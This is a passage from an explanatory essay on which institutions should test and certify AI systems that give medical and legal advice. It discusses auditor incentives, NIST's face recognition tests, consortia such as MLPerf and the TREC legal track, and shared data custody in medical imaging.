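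The June policy could also raise prices, depending on what a doctor's "direction" involves. Two minutes of a doctor's time at $200 an hour costs $6.67, more than the $4 Doctronic charges for a renewal in Utah. If the doctor could instead set rules in advance and check a sample, the cost per renewal would be much lower. If an AI system made severe errors a tenth as often as doctors, requiring a doctor to approve each renewal might do little for safety, and it would price out some patients.

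The AMA has accepted autonomous AI for a narrow task before. It owns the codes that US doctors use to bill, and since 2021 one of these has covered eye checks by autonomous software such as IDx-DR. Applicants for a permanent code of this kind need published evidence that the service works. The AMA therefore already controls one form of approval that AI companies want, but it isn't neutral, because it earns royalties from the codes.

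### Auditors, newcomers and official bodies

Companies that check AI for a living don't compete with doctors or lawyers for patients and clients. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, divides them into three groups:

- Established auditors and law firms already check companies' accounts or legal compliance. A bank might ask its usual auditor whether an AI lending model discriminates.
- Specialist newcomers focus on AI. A company might hire one to find out whether its marketing chatbot could reveal inside information.
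- Bodies designated by an AI law, such as the EU's notified bodies, work under public accreditation and can issue certificates.

A good reputation gives an established firm a reason to be honest. Suppose an auditor has 200 clients who each pay $50,000 a year. If it passes one client's bad product, it protects a $50,000 fee but risks the other $9.95 million. A start-up with two clients would lose half its income by failing one client's product, and has little reputation to lose. In a summary of the paper, Langenbucher warns that newcomers therefore have a rational incentive to issue "overly positive certifications".

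Reputation doesn't always keep established firms honest. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's largest auditors when it approved Enron's misleading accounts. Langenbucher notes that a big client's fees can outweigh the risk to a firm's name, especially if the firm also sells that client consulting. The market may also never notice a bad audit. That risk is greater for AI advice, because a chatbot's mistakes may be scattered among thousands of patients who never learn of each other's cases, while accounting fraud often ends in a visible bankruptcy.

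Most AI audits are also optional, so a company that expects to fail can skip the audit or look for a more lenient auditor. Official bodies have more power where the law requires their approval. The EU's AI Act requires these bodies to have competent staff and liability insurance, and to be independent of the companies they assess and those companies' competitors. The competitor rule is aimed mainly at rival AI makers, but a doctors' association that certified an AI doctor would raise much the same concern.

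Langenbucher rejects strict liability, under which auditors would pay for harm even if they had been careful, because experts still disagree about what terms like "fairness" mean. She would instead have auditors publish their general methods and give each client a short certificate or score, which resembles keeping a test private but making its design public. She also wants auditors to be accredited and subject to rules on independence.

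The UK government hopes to make AI assurance a profession. It counted 524 companies selling AI assurance in 2024, and in September 2025 it published a plan for a group of interested organisations to draw up a code of ethics and a list of the skills assurers need. The government thought certifying individuals was promising, but that it was too early to set quality standards.

Unlike most doctors, a trained assurer would know how to keep test questions secret and calculate a margin of error. The assurer would still need doctors to say whether an answer was dangerous. A new profession of assurers would also soon have its own interests, such as making audits compulsory and limiting who may carry them out.

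### What each institution does well

Guha and colleagues compare four possible organisers of legal AI tests across six decisions. Their "governance bodies" include bar associations, state supreme courts and government agencies.

| Well placed to... | Vendors | Buyers | Academics | Governance bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the tasks | No | No | No | Yes |
| Build the test items | No | Yes | No | No |
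| Design the testing procedure | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Decide what to measure | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Choose which systems to test | No | No | No | Yes |
| Decide what to publish | No | No | No | Yes |

Vendors are poorly placed to make any of the six decisions because they can tilt each one towards their own product. Law firms, as buyers, know what lawyers ask, but they would test only what they use and keep the results from rivals. Governance bodies have a duty to the public and can cover the whole market. Buyers and governance bodies are well placed to make different decisions, and together they cover all six.

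The table shows Guha and colleagues' judgements, some of which are debatable. They think academics struggle with secrecy because journals generally expect them to release their data, but the university team behind NOHARM withheld about 70% of its material. They also think governance bodies would struggle to judge the quality of legal work, which seems too harsh on a bar association with thousands of lawyers.

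The comparison also includes bar associations among the bodies that serve the public, although they also represent lawyers. It would be safer if the associations recruited markers and wrote rubrics, while a public agency with client representatives chose the tasks and set the pass mark.

### NIST's face recognition tests

Guha and colleagues don't look for one ideal organiser. They match three models to three budgets, each roughly a tenth of the one before. With the largest, a single independent institution does everything itself, as the US standards institute NIST does for face recognition. NIST has tested this technology since 1994, and companies have been able to submit software continuously since 2017. A test of software that checks whether two photos show the same person works roughly like this:

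1. A company sends NIST a working copy of its software, usually no more than once every four months. It pays no fee.
2. NIST runs the software on its own computers, using visa photos, police mugshots and other images that it keeps private.
3. The software gives each pair of photos a similarity score. NIST sets a threshold that allows only a small, fixed rate of false matches, then counts how many true matches the software misses.
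4. NIST publishes the results under the company's name and breaks them down by characteristics such as sex, age and country of birth.

Fixing the false-match rate matters because even a small rate can produce many wrong matches in a large search. If software wrongly matches one pair in a million, comparing one photo with 12 million others will produce about 12 wrong matches.

NIST's tests of face recognition software gave buyers a common measure. NIST reported in 2018 that the best software failed in 0.2% of searches through a database of about 12 million people, down from 4% in 2014. Advances in machine learning caused most of this improvement, but without a shared test on private data, buyers would have had to trust the companies' own figures.

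NIST's tests also revealed racial disparities that averages had hidden. In 2019, many of the 189 face recognition algorithms it examined produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. Some algorithms had much smaller gaps, so buyers could choose a fairer one.

Virginia has since written the test into law. Under rules that took effect in 2022, police may use face recognition only if it has scored at least 98% on a relevant set of images in NIST's test, with minimal differences between demographic groups. But the test doesn't cover how police use a match. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a face recognition search pointed to him. Officers hadn't checked his whereabouts, and a better algorithm would not have made them do so.

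NIST has two advantages in testing face recognition that a tester of medical or legal advice would lack. It knows from records who is in each photo, so it needs no experts to mark millions of answers. Companies also give NIST their software, whereas the leading AI developers won't release their best models to outside testers. Guha and colleagues add that a federal agency may be poorly placed to test knowledge of state law, and that recent cuts have weakened NIST. They suggest a large law foundation as an alternative.

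### Consortia and small grants

An institution with a medium budget could bring others together to run the test instead of running it alone. In Guha and colleagues' version for law, public bodies would lead the choice of tasks, academics would design the procedure, law firms would provide money and lawyers, and developers would give technical help.

MLPerf, which measures how fast computers run AI models, has worked this way since 2018. Companies run agreed tasks on their own machines and submit the results with their code. Other entrants can check the submissions before publication. Competitors are good at spotting tricks in each other's code, but they would be less suitable reviewers for a private legal test because they would see the questions.

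The legal track of the Text Retrieval Conference, which NIST ran from 2006 to 2011, is a closer precedent. Teams searched millions of documents for those relevant to an invented lawsuit, and volunteer lawyers and law students marked the teams' results. In later years, a senior lawyer assigned to each lawsuit explained what counted as relevant and ruled on appeals against the marks. The organisers barred participants from using the results in advertising. A similar rule for NOHARM would have prevented claims like those AMBOSS and Doximity made about it.

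Grossman and Cormack used the project's 2009 results to argue that lawyers working with software could find relevant documents at least as well as people who read the whole collection, while looking at only about 2% of it. A federal judge in New York cited their study in 2012 when he approved this kind of search. One of the two systems in the study came from Cormack's university team, but the track's lawyers had judged the documents.

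A consortium can also favour its richest members. Guha and colleagues expect large law firms to steer tests towards corporate work, or to form their own consortium and leave legal-aid groups with a poorer one. Members may also want to see results first, because otherwise firms that paid nothing would benefit equally.

The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include Microsoft, faced suspicions of this kind. It had planned a network of private laboratories to test medical AI. Republican members of Congress objected in 2024 that established companies could influence the assessment of start-ups competing with them. In October 2025 Jim O'Neill, then the deputy health secretary, said that the coalition did not speak for the government. Officials feared that it was becoming an unofficial regulator that would protect big companies. The coalition replied that it was a voluntary group and didn't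 want to regulate anyone.

These objections don't show that the coalition treated any product unfairly. But a company is unlikely to trust a test it thinks its competitors are running, and the same would be true of an AI company that had to satisfy a panel of doctors.

For the smallest budget, Guha and colleagues recommend grants for tests of one narrow subject, starting with tools for people who can't afford a lawyer. Large firms can do some of their own testing, but a tenant asking a chatbot about eviction can't. If it cost $150 to have three lawyers mark each answer, $100,000 would cover about 670 answers. That could be enough to expose serious faults in housing advice in one state, but not to keep the test up to date for years.

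### Shared custody in medicine

The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center, a radiology archive, divides custody in a similar way. The National Institutes of Health began funding it in 2020 to help researchers study COVID-19. The University of Chicago hosts it, and two radiology societies and an association of medical physicists help lead it. Hospitals contribute X-rays and scans with identifying details removed.

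The center releases about 80% of the images and reserves the rest for testing. It splits them so that both parts have a similar mix of patients by characteristics such as age, sex and race. Developers can train on the public images, and the center can then test their software on the reserved ones. This makes contamination much less likely, and no single company holds the test.

The archive now covers more than COVID-19, and its organisers have held public competitions in which teams submit software for testing on unseen images. It is still mainly a research resource, and the FDA doesn't require companies to test their products on the reserved images. Those images would also be of limited use for testing a chatbot's advice, because a scan rarely records what the patient asked or what the doctor recommended.

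In 2018 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, and the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a group to test health AI on data from many countries. Specialists in each subject, such as skin disease or symptom assessment, would agree on the task and the scoring. Developers would submit their systems to a common platform without seeing the test cases.

The group produced guidance and prototype software, but it closed in 2023 without setting up a regular public test across its subjects. The ITU and WHO continued the work through the Global Initiative on AI for Health, a broader programme that includes standards, policy advice and help for countries adopting AI. Neither agency could require a company to submit its product, and a poor country's health ministry may have little say over which chatbots its citizens use.
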